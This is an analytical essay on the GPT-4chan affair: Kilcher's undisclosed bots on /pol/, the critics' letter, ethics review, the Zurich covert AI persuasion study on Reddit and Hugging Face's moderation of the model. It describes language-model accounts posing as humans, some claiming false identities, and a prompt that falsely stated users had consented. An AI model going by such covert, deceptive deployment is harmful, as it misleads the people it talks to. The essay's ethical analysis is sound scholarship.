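If reasonableness depends on purpose, Kilcher's motives matter. Kurenkov looked for them in the messages on Kilcher's Discord server, which anyone could join. He found the plan for a Turing-test paper, and he found that Kilcher's circle had to some extent expected a backlash, particularly from AI ethics researchers. Most of the discussion was about implementation and benchmark results, and Kurenkov found no written discussion of harm or ethics.

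Kilcher's abandoned paper suggests that he was curious about something and did not set out only to annoy people. But it also weakens his claim that research norms don't apply to a YouTuber, because he planned for a time to do research on the same users. Kurenkov does not say when or why Kilcher gave up the paper. If Kilcher designed the bots while he still meant to publish, the posting began as a study and became a prank later.

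The evidence that Kilcher meant to provoke people is suggestive but not strong. Kurenkov concludes only that provocation was "either a desired or an expected outcome", and expecting an angry reaction is different from wanting one. He also notes that his evidence comes from a single text channel and that people may have said something different in voice conversations. Silence about ethics in that channel doesn't prove that Kilcher never thought about it. Kilcher's video opened with disclaimers, his model card warned about offensive output, and he had contacted Hugging Face before publishing.

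Kurenkov also cites a June 7 tweet in which Kilcher wrote that "AI Ethics people" were "just mad I Rick rolled them". In the video, Kilcher had offered viewers a link to the model's worst output that instead led to a Rick Astley song, a prank known as a rickroll. The tweet may therefore be a joke about that link, and he posted it after the criticism had started. It shows that he enjoyed the reaction, but is weak evidence of what he had wanted months earlier.

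Kilcher did not monetize the video, so money was probably not a direct motive, but he may still have gained from the attention. The video had 143,000 views when Kurenkov wrote about it, making it the fifth most viewed on Kilcher's channel.

### Objections to the letter

Dustin Tran, a senior research scientist at Google Brain, opposed the unrestricted deployment of GPT-4chan but also disliked the letter. In a comment quoted by Analytics India Magazine, he described a condemnation letter against "a single independent researcher" as "unnecessary pitchfork behaviour" and said there must be more civil and actionable approaches.

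Tran has a point about how little the letter could achieve. It makes no request of Kilcher and proposes no rule, and by the time it appeared the bots had been off for a month and Hugging Face had blocked downloads. That left only a public judgment of one man, signed by employees of some of the largest AI companies. In the letter's favour, it names only Kilcher because he alone deployed the bots, and it judges what he did with the model. A general statement against deceptive bots would have been kinder to him, but readers would still have known it was about him.

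Kurenkov, who later signed the letter, raised a more practical objection in his essay. He observed that criticizing someone does little good if they wanted controversy, and he hoped his essay would not lead to more criticism of Kilcher on Twitter. Keyes similarly worried about rewarding someone who seeks attention. If they were right about Kilcher's motives, the 360 signatures partly rewarded him. The letter may still have been worthwhile as a message to other developers, who had just seen a stunt like this draw a large audience.

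After arguing publicly with Kilcher, Oakden-Rayner received transphobic and otherwise hateful messages, which Kilcher condemned. Oakden-Rayner presented the abuse as a consequence of speaking out against unethical behaviour in AI. The dispute thus exposed Oakden-Rayner as well as Kilcher to a crowd, and this abuse was far worse than signing a letter against Kilcher.

### Whether there is an "AI community"

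Annette Vee, who teaches at the University of Pittsburgh and wrote *Automated Trolling*, questioned the letter's use of "we". She doubted that there is an "AI community" that can agree on guidelines when models, datasets and courses are open to everyone. In her view, a few hundred credentialed researchers were writing to thousands or perhaps millions of enthusiasts who had never joined any such community. The signatories are slightly more varied, including undergraduates and a school computer science teacher, but nearly all list an employer or a university.

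Vee called both Kilcher's deception and his release of the model clear violations of the ethics guidelines that universities apply, but noted that he worked outside any institution that could enforce them. She also thought he had made a legitimate contribution to research by exposing a poor benchmark, like a red-teamer, who deliberately produces bad output to find a system's weaknesses. She worried more that responsibility was spread across many people and organizations. She asked whether others who made GPT-4chan possible deserve censure too, including 4chan's users, the researchers who collected their posts, OpenAI for developing the GPT models, and Hugging Face.

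Treating the training, the publishing and the running of the bots as separate acts answers part of her question. Many people contributed to the training, and Hugging Face helped publish the model, but Kilcher alone decided to run the bots. The letter condemns that last act, so its signatories can blame him for it without first working out who was responsible for the other two.

Her doubt about who can set norms is harder to answer. *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (2023) discusses possible remedies, such as a shared institution for language researchers, common principles for releasing models, and formal risk assessments before release. It also notes that some developers may ignore the norms, and that norms restricting release may concentrate know-how.

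A norm backed only by disapproval works on people who care what the community thinks. Kilcher did, at least in part. He was chief technology officer of the AI company DeepJudge, he had considered writing a paper, and many AI researchers watched his videos, so a letter from Bengio and 359 others could harm him professionally. Such a letter could do little to the pseudonymous Reddit commenter who had trained a model on old 4chan posts at home for nostalgia.

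## Did posting as people on /pol/ wrong or harm anyone?

An act can wrong people without harming them. Secretly reading a friend's diary wrongs the friend, even if nothing bad comes of it. Kilcher's critics said that he had wronged /pol/ users by experimenting on them without consent, and that his bots had done harm.

### The ethics-board argument

In a tweet that Mellor quotes, Oakden-Rayner criticized the posting by describing it as a mock study plan. A bot would post 30,000 discriminatory comments on a public forum with "many underage users and members of the groups targeted in the comments" "to see what happens", and the researchers would not inform anyone or ask for consent. Oakden-Rayner concluded that no ethics board would approve this. In KCramer's discussion on Hugging Face, Oakden-Rayner explained that medicine takes consent seriously because of its history of harmful experiments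 on disempowered people, and added that sites like 4chan carry a known risk of radicalizing teenagers.

The claim about teenagers is plausible, but Oakden-Rayner gave no figures, and Hine and colleagues noted in 2016 how little researchers knew about 4chan's user base. Even without figures, an ethics committee would expect the researcher to keep minors out, and Kilcher could not check anyone's age on a board without accounts.

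US federal rules generally require a committee to review research that intervenes in people's lives, and require the researcher to get informed consent. The rules exempt some harmless behavioural studies from review. An advisory committee to the US health department explains the conditions in HHS's *Attachment B* (2017). The subjects must be adults who agree beforehand to take part. The intervention can last at most a few hours on a single day, and the researcher must have no reason to think the subjects will find it offensive. The researcher can deceive the subjects only if they agree beforehand to be misled or kept unaware of the study's purpose.

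Two of the committee's examples show what the exemption covers. It covers a study in which restaurant customers agree to fill in a survey, knowing that they will learn some details of the study only afterwards, and researchers vary whether the restaurant suggests a tip. In the other example, researchers change the timing of a pedestrian signal and film how people react. This study is not exempt unless the pedestrians agreed in advance, however trivial the risk.

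Kilcher's bots would have failed all of these conditions, but that only means a committee has to review the study. The committee can waive consent if the risk is minimal, the study would be impracticable with consent, and the waiver does not harm the subjects' rights or welfare. It can also require the researcher to explain the study to the subjects afterwards. Kilcher could have argued that asking for consent would make a covert Turing test impossible.

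Minimal risk would have been harder to show. The rules define it by comparison with the risks people ordinarily meet in daily life, and a regular /pol/ user meets a lot of abuse. Kilcher's point that his bots added nothing unusual is strongest here. But ethicists disagree about whether "daily life" means the subject's own life or that of people in general. If it means people in general, a researcher can't justify abusing people by pointing out that others already do. A committee would also have asked why the test needed hateful posts, since Kilcher could have filtered out the worst of them and still learned whether users took the bots for people. Oakden-Rayner was probably right about the experiment as Kilcher ran it. A filtered version, explained to users afterwards, would have had a better chance of approval.

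No committee had authority over Kilcher, however. The US rules cover research that federal agencies conduct or fund, and many universities apply them to all their staff, but they don't apply to a private person running his own project. Kilcher's abandoned plan for a paper makes the run look more like research, but it doesn't bring him under those rules. He probably broke no research regulations, but the reason for asking consent still applied to him, because people should be able to decide whether to be test subjects, whoever runs the test.

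### Does expecting bots amount to consent?

Kilcher answered, in a message that The Gradient reproduces, that "both bots and very bad language are completely expected on /pol/". But people on /pol/ can expect bots and bad language without agreeing to them.

Users of /pol/ accept some deception by taking part, a little like poker players accepting bluffs, but they had not clearly accepted bots. They pick joke flags and post things they don't mean, so nobody there can count on a stranger being sincere. However, 4chan tried to keep automated posters out, so the site, at least, had not accepted them. Even the users who guessed that the Seychelles poster was a bot did not think of a language model, so they can hardly have agreed to talk to one.

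Kilcher therefore wronged the people who took his bots for human, though not gravely. They spent time on conversations with a machine, and he deceived them mainly to make an entertaining video. The deception was less of a betrayal because they already distrusted each other. He revealed it on YouTube about two weeks later, when 4chan would already have deleted the threads, so a user who had argued with one of the bots might never have found out.

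### Were readers worse off?

Roman Ring, a research engineer at Google's AI lab DeepMind, tweeted that GPT-4chan "self-evidently contributed to 4chan's echo chamber, amplifying and solidifying their opinions". He added that it might have pushed somebody over the edge. The bots did add posts to the echo chamber, but it is not self-evident that they hardened anyone's opinions.

A rough calculation suggests that even on their busiest day, the bots probably changed the number of rude posts a reader saw by only a couple in a hundred. Suppose that 37% of human posts are openly rude, as in the /pol/ dataset, and that bots write a tenth of all posts. If the bots are as rude as the humans, someone who reads 100 posts sees 37 rude ones, the same as without bots. If 60% of the bots' posts are rude, the reader sees about 39, and if only 20% are, about 35.

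This calculation leaves out the effect of getting a reply. Most posts on /pol/ get none, so a bot's reply may have been the only one some users got. If the bot agreed with them, they may have felt that a stranger shared their view, which is how an echo chamber is thought to work. The reply could also have been an insult or an empty post.

Anna Rogers, another AI researcher, tweeted that forum users see synthetic hate speech no matter which program generates it, and that "mental health issues are cumulative, like passive smoking". Jonathan Mannhart likewise compared Kilcher to a polluter who demands to see one case of lung cancer that his own smoke caused. This is a good answer to Kilcher's demand for a concrete instance, because many small exposures can do damage that nobody can trace to any one of them.

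The same argument implies that Kilcher's share of the damage was small. /pol/ gets 150,000 posts a day, or about 55 million a year, and the bots posted 30,000. If harm grows in proportion to the number of posts, the bots added about 0.05% to whatever harm the board does in a year. The comparison with passive smoking is also imperfect, since /pol/ readers choose to read the board, and the bystanders are the people whom some of those readers later abuse.

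Kilcher told Vice that his bots were "by far the mildest, most timid content you'll find on 4chan" and that nobody there was "even a bit hurt". The first claim is hard to believe, because in his video he had praised the model for perfectly capturing the board's offensiveness. Most human posts on /pol/ are not openly rude, so the bots would have had to be very polite to be the mildest content there. He also had no way of knowing how thousands of anonymous readers felt.

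Some claims on the other side are no better supported. The OECD's *AI Bot Trained on 4chan Floods Forum with Hate Speech*, an entry in a database of AI incidents, says the bots "caused significant harm to online communities". The entry cites no measurement of harm, and the OECD labels its text as AI-generated.

Keyes thought it was a mistake to wait for harm to be measured, because it was "so obviously foreseeable". Keyes compared the project to throwing gas station cards over a prison wall, which is stupid even before any parolee sets a fire. Imposing a serious risk on people can be wrong even if no harm results. But the comparison assumes that harm was likely, and it is disputed whether a few days of extra posts on /pol/ were likely to cause any.

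### What controlled studies and the logs can tell

Experiments with chatbots give some idea of how much covert machine-written text changes people's opinions. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Kalla (2026) randomly assigned 3,160 people to use a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up, an ordinary chatbot, or an ordinary chatbot followed by one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert argument moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no policy question. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points.

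Ring worried that the bots would strengthen views people already held. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* reports a randomized experiment with 1,968 participants that tested whether conversations with GPT-4 could make people hold political attitudes more or less strongly. The conversations weakened participants' attitudes but did not strengthen them.

Both results count somewhat against the idea that a few days of bot posts hardened the opinions of typical /pol/ users. But neither study tested hateful posts, and participants in both talked to a single chatbot, whereas ten bots on an anonymous board can look like ten people who agree. The experiments also can't rule out Ring's other suggestion, that the bots pushed one person over the edge. If the posts had a drastic effect on one reader in 10,000, an experiment with 3,160 people would most likely miss it.

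Nobody measured the effect on /pol/ users. Researchers could partly fill this gap with the logs Kilcher offered them. To test his claim that the bots' posts were mild, they could score those posts for toxicity and compare them with human posts from the same days. Because poster IDs link a person's posts within a thread, they could also check whether people became ruder after a bot replied to them. Outside archives hold the same threads, but with the logs, researchers could identify the posts from the nine bots that nobody noticed.

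Nobody could learn from the logs what happened to people who read without posting, what anyone did after leaving the thread, or how old anyone was. Even a change in tone would be hard to interpret, because the bots may have replied mostly in threads that were already getting heated. To avoid that problem, Kilcher would have had to pick the bots' threads at random and leave a comparable set alone. Apparently nobody has published a study based on the logs.

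### The Zurich experiment on Reddit

Three years later, researchers linked to the University of Zurich did measure their bots' effect. From November 2024 to March 2025, they ran undisclosed AI accounts on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum with almost four million members. Users there post an opinion, invite others to argue against it, and award a "delta" to any reply that changes their mind.

The team's own summary, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), describes the method. A program randomly assigned each post to one of three conditions, and language models drafted 16 replies. Another model chose the best in a knockout tournament, and the account usually posted it after about 15 minutes. A team member reviewed every comment for harmful content.

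| Who wrote the comments | Comments that earned a delta | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Models given only the post | 17% | 12–23% |
| Models also given the author's inferred age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics | 18% | 13–25% |
| A model fine-tuned on comments that had earned deltas | 9% | 5–14% |
| Human users | 3% | 2–3% |

These results are weaker than they look. The team commented on 1,061 posts but dropped those that later disappeared, which left 478. If none of the dropped posts had earned a delta and the three groups were about equal in size, the overall rate for the AI comments would fall from roughly 15% to 7%, still more than twice the human rate. University of Melbourne's *We can’t tell if we’re being persuaded by a person* objects that the team did not control for other bots and trolls on the forum. A delta may also reflect courtesy toward a good argument rather than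 a lasting change of mind.

Even taken at face value, the numbers are weak evidence about /pol/. Users of r/changemyview ask strangers to persuade them, and the Zurich models were much stronger than GPT-J and were instructed to persuade. The Zurich model most similar to GPT-4chan was fine-tuned to write like the community, and it earned about half as many deltas as the others.

The Zurich deception was more personal than Kilcher's. The accounts posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, among others. Jaidka and Ahmed (2026), in *How Far Did They Go?*, used a language model to classify the 1,532 comments the forum's moderators later released. In 42.9% of them, the account claimed an identity or experience of its own. By comparison, one of Kilcher's bots mentioned a wife. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who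 Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reported that the Zurich team also had a model infer personal details from users' posting histories, using a prompt that falsely stated the users had given informed consent.

The Zurich team reported that no user ever suggested the comments came from an AI. Many /pol/ users were suspicious within two days, but Kilcher's first bot posted more in a day than all the Zurich accounts together posted in three months, on average.

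The researchers told the moderators in March 2025, after the experiment, and the moderators told the forum on April 26. The moderators also complained to the university and asked it to block publication. In Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), a moderator said the forum gladly helps researchers who ask first, but these researchers had manipulated its members. Reddit banned the accounts, and its chief lawyer, Ben Lee, called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level" and announced formal legal demands. Reddit also stepped up its efforts to verify that users are human, according to Marketplace's *Controversial Reddit AI study raises wider ethical concerns* (2025).

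The researchers at first defended the study as important enough to justify breaking the forum's rules, but they later apologized and decided not to publish. The university also defended the study at first. It told the moderators that the risks were minimal and that suppressing the results would be disproportionate, although it formally warned the principal investigator.

Sara Gilbert, who directs research at Cornell's Citizens and Technology Lab, thought the r/changemyview experiment had damaged the forum, because people who suspect each other of being bots may stop arguing in good faith. Jaidka and Ahmed similarly point out that research ethics focuses on individual consent and can miss harm to a community. Kilcher's bots may have done similar damage on /pol/, where users kept accusing each other of being bots after he had turned his off. Those accusations are the clearest sign that the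 run affected anyone, though /pol/ had much less trust to lose than r/changemyview, and some people would welcome further damage to it.

### What ethics review achieved

The Zurich team wrote that the university's ethics committee had approved the study, which seems to contradict Oakden-Rayner's claim that no board would pass an experiment like Kilcher's. But according to the university, the committee had called the study "exceptionally challenging" and advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and follow the platform's rules. Engadget's *Researchers secretly experimented on Reddit users with AI-generated comments* reports that r/changemyview bans bots and requires users to disclose AI-written comments, so following the rules would have ruled out the experiment as the team ran it. The committee therefore identified the main problems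 in a study that involved no hate speech, and would presumably have objected more strongly to Kilcher's plan.

The researchers did not follow the advice, which was not binding. According to the University of Melbourne article, they also changed the study from the values-based arguments the committee had approved to replies tailored to users' personal details, for which they never sought approval. Swissinfo's *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries* reports that the committee saw the plan in April 2024 and that, by the university's account, the lead researcher left in September, before starting the experiment. The university concluded that the researchers alone were responsible. That fits poorly with the formal warning, which suggests that the university still considered the principal investigator answerable to it.

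This kind of review can't stop someone who is willing to ignore it, and it doesn't cover someone like Kilcher. In the Zurich case, it left a record of the committee's advice, which made the team's conduct much harder to defend. The university, whose reputation was at stake, promised a stricter process in which researchers would coordinate with online communities before experimenting on them. Kilcher had no committee to tell him to do that, but he could still have asked 4chan's staff, and they might have agreed.

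## Did publishing the model make abuse easier? Hugging Face's decision

Kilcher consulted Hugging Face, the model hub that was to host the model, a few weeks before he released it. Its staff did not ask him to wait, which they later regretted. Within a week of the video, they had defended hosting the model, then restricted access to it, and then disabled downloads. By then, people had downloaded it more than 1,400 times.

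### From hosting to an indefinite block

When Kilcher contacted Hugging Face, it was still working on gating, which makes users identify themselves, accept terms or get approval before they can download a model. Lewis Tunstall of Hugging Face confirmed this in a tweet reproduced by The Gradient, and said the company should probably have asked Kilcher to delay until it had "stronger guardrails in place". Kilcher must have contacted the company around the time the bots were running, in mid-May. Delangue, the chief executive, later wrote that Hugging Face would probably have tried to talk Kilcher out of the posting if he had asked, which suggests that he discussed only the model.

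The model went up on Hugging Face on June 3, along with the video. Oakden-Rayner tweeted that day to ask Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethics researcher at the company, whether she knew it was there. Delangue gave the company's answer on June 6, in the discussion KCramer had opened. He said that after "a lot of internal debate", Hugging Face would leave the model up on two conditions. The model card and the video had to warn clearly about the model and about /pol/, and the inference widget, which lets visitors run a model on its page without downloading it, had to be off.

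Delangue thought it was useful for the field to see what a model trained on such data could do and how it compared with GPT-3. He also expected the model to draw attention to the risks of others like it, and said it had exposed limits in existing benchmarks. Finally, he argued that developers sometimes already train large models on text from places like 4chan, so a model trained only on that text might help researchers study it and perhaps remove it or reduce its effects.

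These are reasons for letting researchers have the model, but Delangue's conditions did not restrict it to researchers. A user called smurtis pointed out that the widget was a minor risk because it produced one text at a time, while anyone with the weights could automatically generate many orders of magnitude more, as Kilcher had just demonstrated. Kilcher also ran a website where anyone could try the model, so people could still use it there after the widget was switched off. smurtis suggested disabling this and other high-risk models until gating was ready, and two other users agreed.

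Hugging Face chose to finish the gate instead. According to Mellor, Delangue tweeted on June 7 that a rushed first version was live and that the technical team in Paris had started on it as soon as they woke up. A user who clicked through the gate soon reported that the model would not load. The cause may have been a fault in the new feature or the start of the block.

The gate lasted three days at most. *Moderating Model Marketplaces*, by Robert Gorwa and Michael Veale, cites several of the comments by web addresses that encode when each was posted. Delangue made his statement on June 6, someone replied on June 10 to the news that downloads were off, and an indefinite block was announced on June 15. Hugging Face therefore disabled downloads between June 7 and June 10 and made the block indefinite about a week later.

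Hugging Face's staff gave a different reason each time. In *Conditions for availability*, Kilcher, posting as ykilcher, asked what he could do to get the model back. A staff member who posts as meg replied that the company had weighed open, reproducible research against the spread of racist, sexist and similar content that "directly hurts people". The company had first tried to work with Kilcher on changes to the page, but when time ran out, it gave more weight to the concern about harm than to openness.

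In its June 15 announcement, Hugging Face acknowledged the research interest in the model but gave a practical reason for its decision. Staff "couldn't identify a licensing / gating mechanism" that would ensure people used the model only for research. No gating mechanism can ensure that. The registration system that Oakden-Rayner wanted to borrow from medicine doesn't ensure good behaviour either, but it records who has the data and what they promised to do with it, which deters some people and makes others traceable.

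Kilcher had written that he would accept warnings, registration or any other condition. Someone who replied to his post suggested a stronger restriction, requiring users to describe their planned research. Kilcher did have reservations about two edits that staff had proposed, one prohibiting all experiments with humans and the other tying the definition of misuse to other websites' terms of service.

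He was right about the terms of service. Hugging Face replaced the download with a notice, *Access to this model has been disabled*, which defines misuse as intentionally generating harmful content "on all websites where bots are prohibited". Read literally, this definition doesn't cover harassing people on a site that allows bots.

The Algorithmic Bridge's *GPT-4chan the Worst AI Ever*, published the day after the announcement, defended the block as a safeguard until better methods exist, but also argued that good gates would prevent most misuse. This is a better case for the block than Hugging Face's own. The company had only a hastily built gate in June 2022 and could reasonably decide not to rely on it for this model. But that would justify a block only until the gate improved, and the notice was still up in November 2025.

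### Downloads and copies

Reported download counts vary. João Gui, a researcher at the AI company Cohere, put the number at over a thousand on June 6. Arthur Holland Michel tweeted a figure of 1.5k on June 7, and The Gradient gives over 1,400 for the whole period before removal. These look like readings of the same rising counter, since a total of, say, 1,470 is over 1,400 and rounds to 1.5k. If so, nearly all the downloads came in the first four or five days, before the gate was added or just as it was.

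Kurenkov wrote that academics intent on research were clearly not behind these downloads, but some academics must have been, and nobody knows how many. There may also have been fewer people than downloads, because one person can download the same files several times. The video had 143,000 views, so one download per hundred views would account for all the downloads, and many of those viewers were probably just curious.

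Some users had already copied the model to other sites. When the gate caused trouble, one of them offered his copy in the discussion, and others shared links on social media. Kilcher asked whether he could link to another source from the model card. A staff member thought not, since that would defeat the purpose of limiting access. In a note now on the card, Kilcher says he has no connection with any of the copies.

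The block itself gave some people a reason to make copies. In a later comment, someone writing for Cynthia Systems, a self-described private California corporation, warned Hugging Face about antitrust law and said the company would back up models that others might consider inappropriate.

The same thing happened on a larger scale in 2025, when the model-sharing site Civitai announced a ban on models of real people. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reports that Civitai promised uploaders a short period before removal, and that its users organized on Discord to archive the models and re-upload them to Hugging Face. GPT-4chan's users had a similar warning in June 2022, because critics publicly called for the model's removal for days before it happened.

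A hub therefore has most control over a model before anyone has downloaded it. Removing the model later still makes it harder to get. By June 10, when Fortune published Mellor's article, readers could no longer download it with one click from a well-known site. Model files can also hide malicious code. Hugging Face has a partner that scans for it, according to *Hugging Face*, a page by Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety. Someone who gets a copy from a stranger may have to trust that the file is safe.

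But the notice is most likely to deter people who respect it. One commenter, apparently Kilcher, asked for a timeline because many researchers wanted to run evaluations. Unlike a troll, a university lab would hesitate to use an unofficial copy of a model its host had blocked for safety reasons.

### What the weights added to existing tools

How much the downloads matter depends on the marginal risk, which is the harm a release makes possible beyond what existing tools already allowed. Kilcher raised this question when he challenged Oakden-Rayner to name a concrete harm that would be possible with GPT-4chan but not with GPT-2 (an OpenAI model from 2019), GPT-J or "a simple database of swear words".

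He also denied in a tweet that he had made automated hate speech easier to spread. He had withheld the bot code, most sites require logins, so his way of posting would not work there, and even 4chan had blocked him. When Kurenkov pressed him, he conceded that the effect of more information "is never exactly zero" but doubted that it was significant.

Kurenkov replied that Kilcher had completed several of the steps for anyone who wanted to build a hate-speech bot. Kilcher had outlined how to make the model, published the finished weights, and provided code for running them on a server. Kurenkov granted that the remaining step might be the hardest, but thought the others were far from trivial for many people.

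| What a bot's operator needs | What Kilcher supplied | What people could already get |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge that it can work | A popular video | Research papers on generating hate speech |
| A model that writes like /pol/ | Finished weights | GPT-J, its fine-tuning guide and the /pol/ dataset |
| A way to run the model | Server code | Code for running GPT-J |
| A program that posts and gets past a site's defences | Nothing | Whatever the operator could write or find |

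The comparison with a program that strings swear words together is the weakest part of Kilcher's challenge. Such a program repeats itself and is easy to filter, and nobody would argue with it for two days. GPT-4chan is a fine-tuned version of GPT-J, which was free to download, so GPT-J is a much better comparison.

An operator could have made something similar without repeating Kilcher's whole training run. At the speed and post length assumed earlier (5,000 tokens a second, 40 tokens a post), fine-tuning GPT-J on 100,000 /pol/ posts would take about 13 minutes. Dawkins and colleagues made GPT-4o's tweets much harder to recognize using only 2,000 examples. An operator could even have skipped the training and pasted a real thread into GPT-J, since a base model tends to continue text in the same style. The result would probably have been less consistent than GPT-4chan, but good enough for trolling.

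This calculation leaves out the work of learning how to train a model. Someone has to rent the right hardware, convert the posts into training text and fix whatever breaks. The finished weights were therefore most useful to people who could write a posting bot but had never trained a model, and in 2022 that surely included many spammers. Kurenkov had this group in mind when he wrote that the release would help someone familiar with programming but not with AI.

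The model's main benefit to abusers was volume. A person who wants to send someone a hateful message can type it, and thousands of people on /pol/ do so every day. A model becomes useful to an abuser who wants hundreds of different messages an hour. That abuser also needs many accounts and a way past the site's defences, which are harder to get than the messages and which Kilcher did not provide. So the release probably made abuse easier for a fairly small group of people.

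Even a small risk can be unjustified if it is easy to avoid, and this one was easy to avoid. Kurenkov noted that Kilcher could have offered the weights only to researchers who contacted him, as he did with the bots' logs. There was precedent for limiting access. OpenAI had released GPT-2 in stages in 2019, and users of ToxiGen, a dataset of machine-written hate speech for training detectors, had to fill in a form stating their intentions. Kurenkov listed four research projects that generated hate speech in order to detect it, and none had published a model trained to produce it.

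Restricting access through forms and vetting would have put independent researchers like Kilcher at a disadvantage, because they often don't have a university address. But Kilcher could have judged requests by his own criteria, and none of the research he hoped for required giving strangers the model on the first day.

A reader of The Algorithmic Bridge rejected this line of argument in a comment. He wrote that if he used GPT-4chan for harm, the responsibility "would lie solely with me", and that sharing a model violates nobody's rights until a particular person suffers. He is right that the abuser would bear most of the blame, but the publisher could still bear some. Leaving a loaded gun in a park is wrong even before anybody picks it up. The disagreement about GPT-4chan is over how dangerous the model was.

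### Misuse since 2022

Kilcher demanded an example of concrete harm within days of publishing the model. Kurenkov called this reply "borderline absurd" and compared it to releasing a malware toolkit and declaring it harmless a few days later because nobody had yet shown any damage. He was right that it was too soon to judge, but more than four years have now passed, so the absence of reported harm is stronger evidence than it was then.

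There appears to be no documented case of anyone using the downloaded model for harassment, spam or propaganda. The AI Incident Database classifies the episode under exposure to toxic content, which describes what Kilcher's own bots did.

This is better evidence against widespread misuse than against occasional misuse. GPT-4chan's posts carry no mark of their origin, and nobody would think to investigate them on the sites where they would fit in best. If outsiders had a 5% chance of tracing any one campaign to the model, there would be about a 60% chance that ten campaigns all stayed hidden, but only about an 8% chance that fifty did. The 5% is a guess, and if the true figure is lower, more misuse could have gone unnoticed. Still, the model does not seem to have caused the "nightmare of automated hate speech generation" that Gui described in a tweet.

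### Moderating something that is both content and a tool

According to *Moderating Model Marketplaces*, Hugging Face had no content policy when Kilcher uploaded GPT-4chan, so he had not violated one. Without a policy to apply, the staff had to decide what kind of thing a model is while users argued with them in public.

Gorwa and Veale attribute the difficulty to the fact that a model can be treated as both content and a tool. Platforms have long judged posts and videos, which moderators can look at. A file of weights contains no sentences for a moderator to read, but it can produce an unlimited number of offensive ones. Someone with a copy may use it to study hate speech or to spread it.

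The people in Kilcher's discussion disagreed along these lines without quite noticing. When meg wrote about the propagation of racist content that hurts people, a user answered that "a model is a tool" and compared it to a knife, which can hurt people or protect them. The comparison works for GPT-J but less well for GPT-4chan, which Kilcher had fine-tuned specifically to write like /pol/, although the results could be used for detection as well as trolling. By June 15 Hugging Face was also treating the model as a tool, since it based the indefinite block on how people might use it.

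Hosting is close to the last point where anyone can intervene with an open model. Tech Policy Press' *AI's Content Moderation Moment Is Here* uses GPT-4chan as its example of moderation at this stage, after describing how the makers of image generators block certain words in prompts and how app developers add their own precautions. A company that runs a model on its own servers can keep adjusting such filters. But once a user has downloaded the weights, the hosting site cannot see the prompts or the output, and deleting its own copy does not affect the user's.

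The choice of gate therefore matters. Gorwa and Veale are sceptical about gates and warn of "friction theatre". A button that anyone can click delays honest and dishonest users alike by a few seconds. A more effective gate needs someone to read the applications and reject some of them, and a hub with a vast number of models doesn't have time for that. The developer is the most likely person to do it, but may have little reason to be strict.

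### Hugging Face's rules in 2026

Hugging Face published content policies in August 2022, two months after it blocked GPT-4chan, and again in June 2023. It can now respond to models that its community flags as high risk by making them less visible in feeds and the trending tab, asking the developer to make them private, gating them or disabling access. Developers can also add a "Not For All Audiences" tag, which puts a warning in front of the model's page. GPT-4chan went from open to gated to disabled in a week, while the company was still building its gating feature.

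Users still have a part in these decisions. According to Hugging Face's *Moderation*, anyone who reports a model gives a reason, such as an ethical or legal issue, and the report opens a public discussion, much like the one Cramer started. The company's *Ethics and Society Newsletter #3* describes its approach as analysing the tensions in each context, in discussion with staff and users.

It is unclear whether Hugging Face's current rules would bar GPT-4chan. *Hugging Face Content Policy*, a summary by ConductAtlas, which tracks companies' terms, describes absolute bans on sexual material involving minors and on illegal content. It also says users must reduce the risk of misuse before uploading anything that could generate child sexual exploitation or pro-terror material. A model of /pol/ might fall under the pro-terror rule because of the board's links to white-supremacist violence, but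 someone would have to make that case.

The staff would more likely rely on a clause that lets them moderate models case by case, even where no listed ban clearly applies. ConductAtlas notes that the clause doesn't define the criteria. A developer in Kilcher's position would find more written rules than he did, but could hardly predict the outcome better.

Enforcing the policy has been a bigger problem than its wording. In July 2026 Senator Margaret Hassan wrote to Delangue about tools on Hugging Face that make fake nude images of real people, which the policy forbids (US Congress Joint Economic Committee, 2026). She cited a review by AI Forensics, a technology watchdog, of nearly 500 Spaces, the apps that run in a visitor's browser. Of these, 3% showed evidence of checking their output, and none checked the prompts or images that users put in. Hugging Face had reportedly said that filtering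 prompts or scanning outputs across the whole platform was not technically possible.

AI Forensics also set up Spaces that it did not advertise for sexual purposes, and 73% of the requests it received were sexual. More than 80% of those sexual requests sought to undress or otherwise sexualize someone. Many people will evidently abuse a tool that runs in a browser and takes no skill. This suggests that Delangue's condition about the widget was more useful than smurtis allowed, at least for limiting casual abuse. The comparison is limited, because anyone can write an insult but few people can fake a convincing photograph by hand.

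### Open and gated successors

At least two developers have since published models in the spirit of GPT-4chan on Hugging Face, under very different terms. In early 2025, someone using the name v2ray uploaded GPT4chan-8B and a larger version. According to *GPT4chan Series Release*, the training posts come from 4chan boards other than /pol/ and mostly date from 2023. Yotsuba, from a group called frzr-labs, is the closer successor, trained on a cleaned version of the same /pol/ dataset that Kilcher used.

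| | GPT-4chan | GPT4chan-8B | Yotsuba |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | GPT-J, 6 billion weights | Meta's Llama 3.1, 8 billion | Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, 7 billion |
| Training text | /pol/, 2016–2019 | Other 4chan boards, mostly 2023 | Over 2 million /pol/ threads, 2016–2019 |
| Download from Hugging Face | Blocked | Open (March 2025) | Case by case |
| Main limit on use | Notice about misuse | Research-only disclaimer | No output to people who have not consented |

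*GPT4chan-8B*, v2ray's page for the open model, lists the weights under the MIT licence, a standard software licence that lets people use, change and share a work with almost no conditions. v2ray's announcement says the models are for research only, but that disclaimer has little force when the licence permits nearly everything. The announcement also tells users to moderate the responses "before sending it online", so v2ray evidently expected some of them to post the output.

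v2ray's reason for making the models bears on Kilcher's argument that others could easily build the same thing. For a long time after the original, v2ray wrote, there had been no serious models fine-tuned on 4chan data. If that is right, hardly anyone took the trouble in more than two years, although the data and the starting models were free. This supports Kurenkov's point that a finished model saves work people would otherwise not do. It also suggests that few people badly wanted such a model, or that those who did were content with the copies of Kilcher's.

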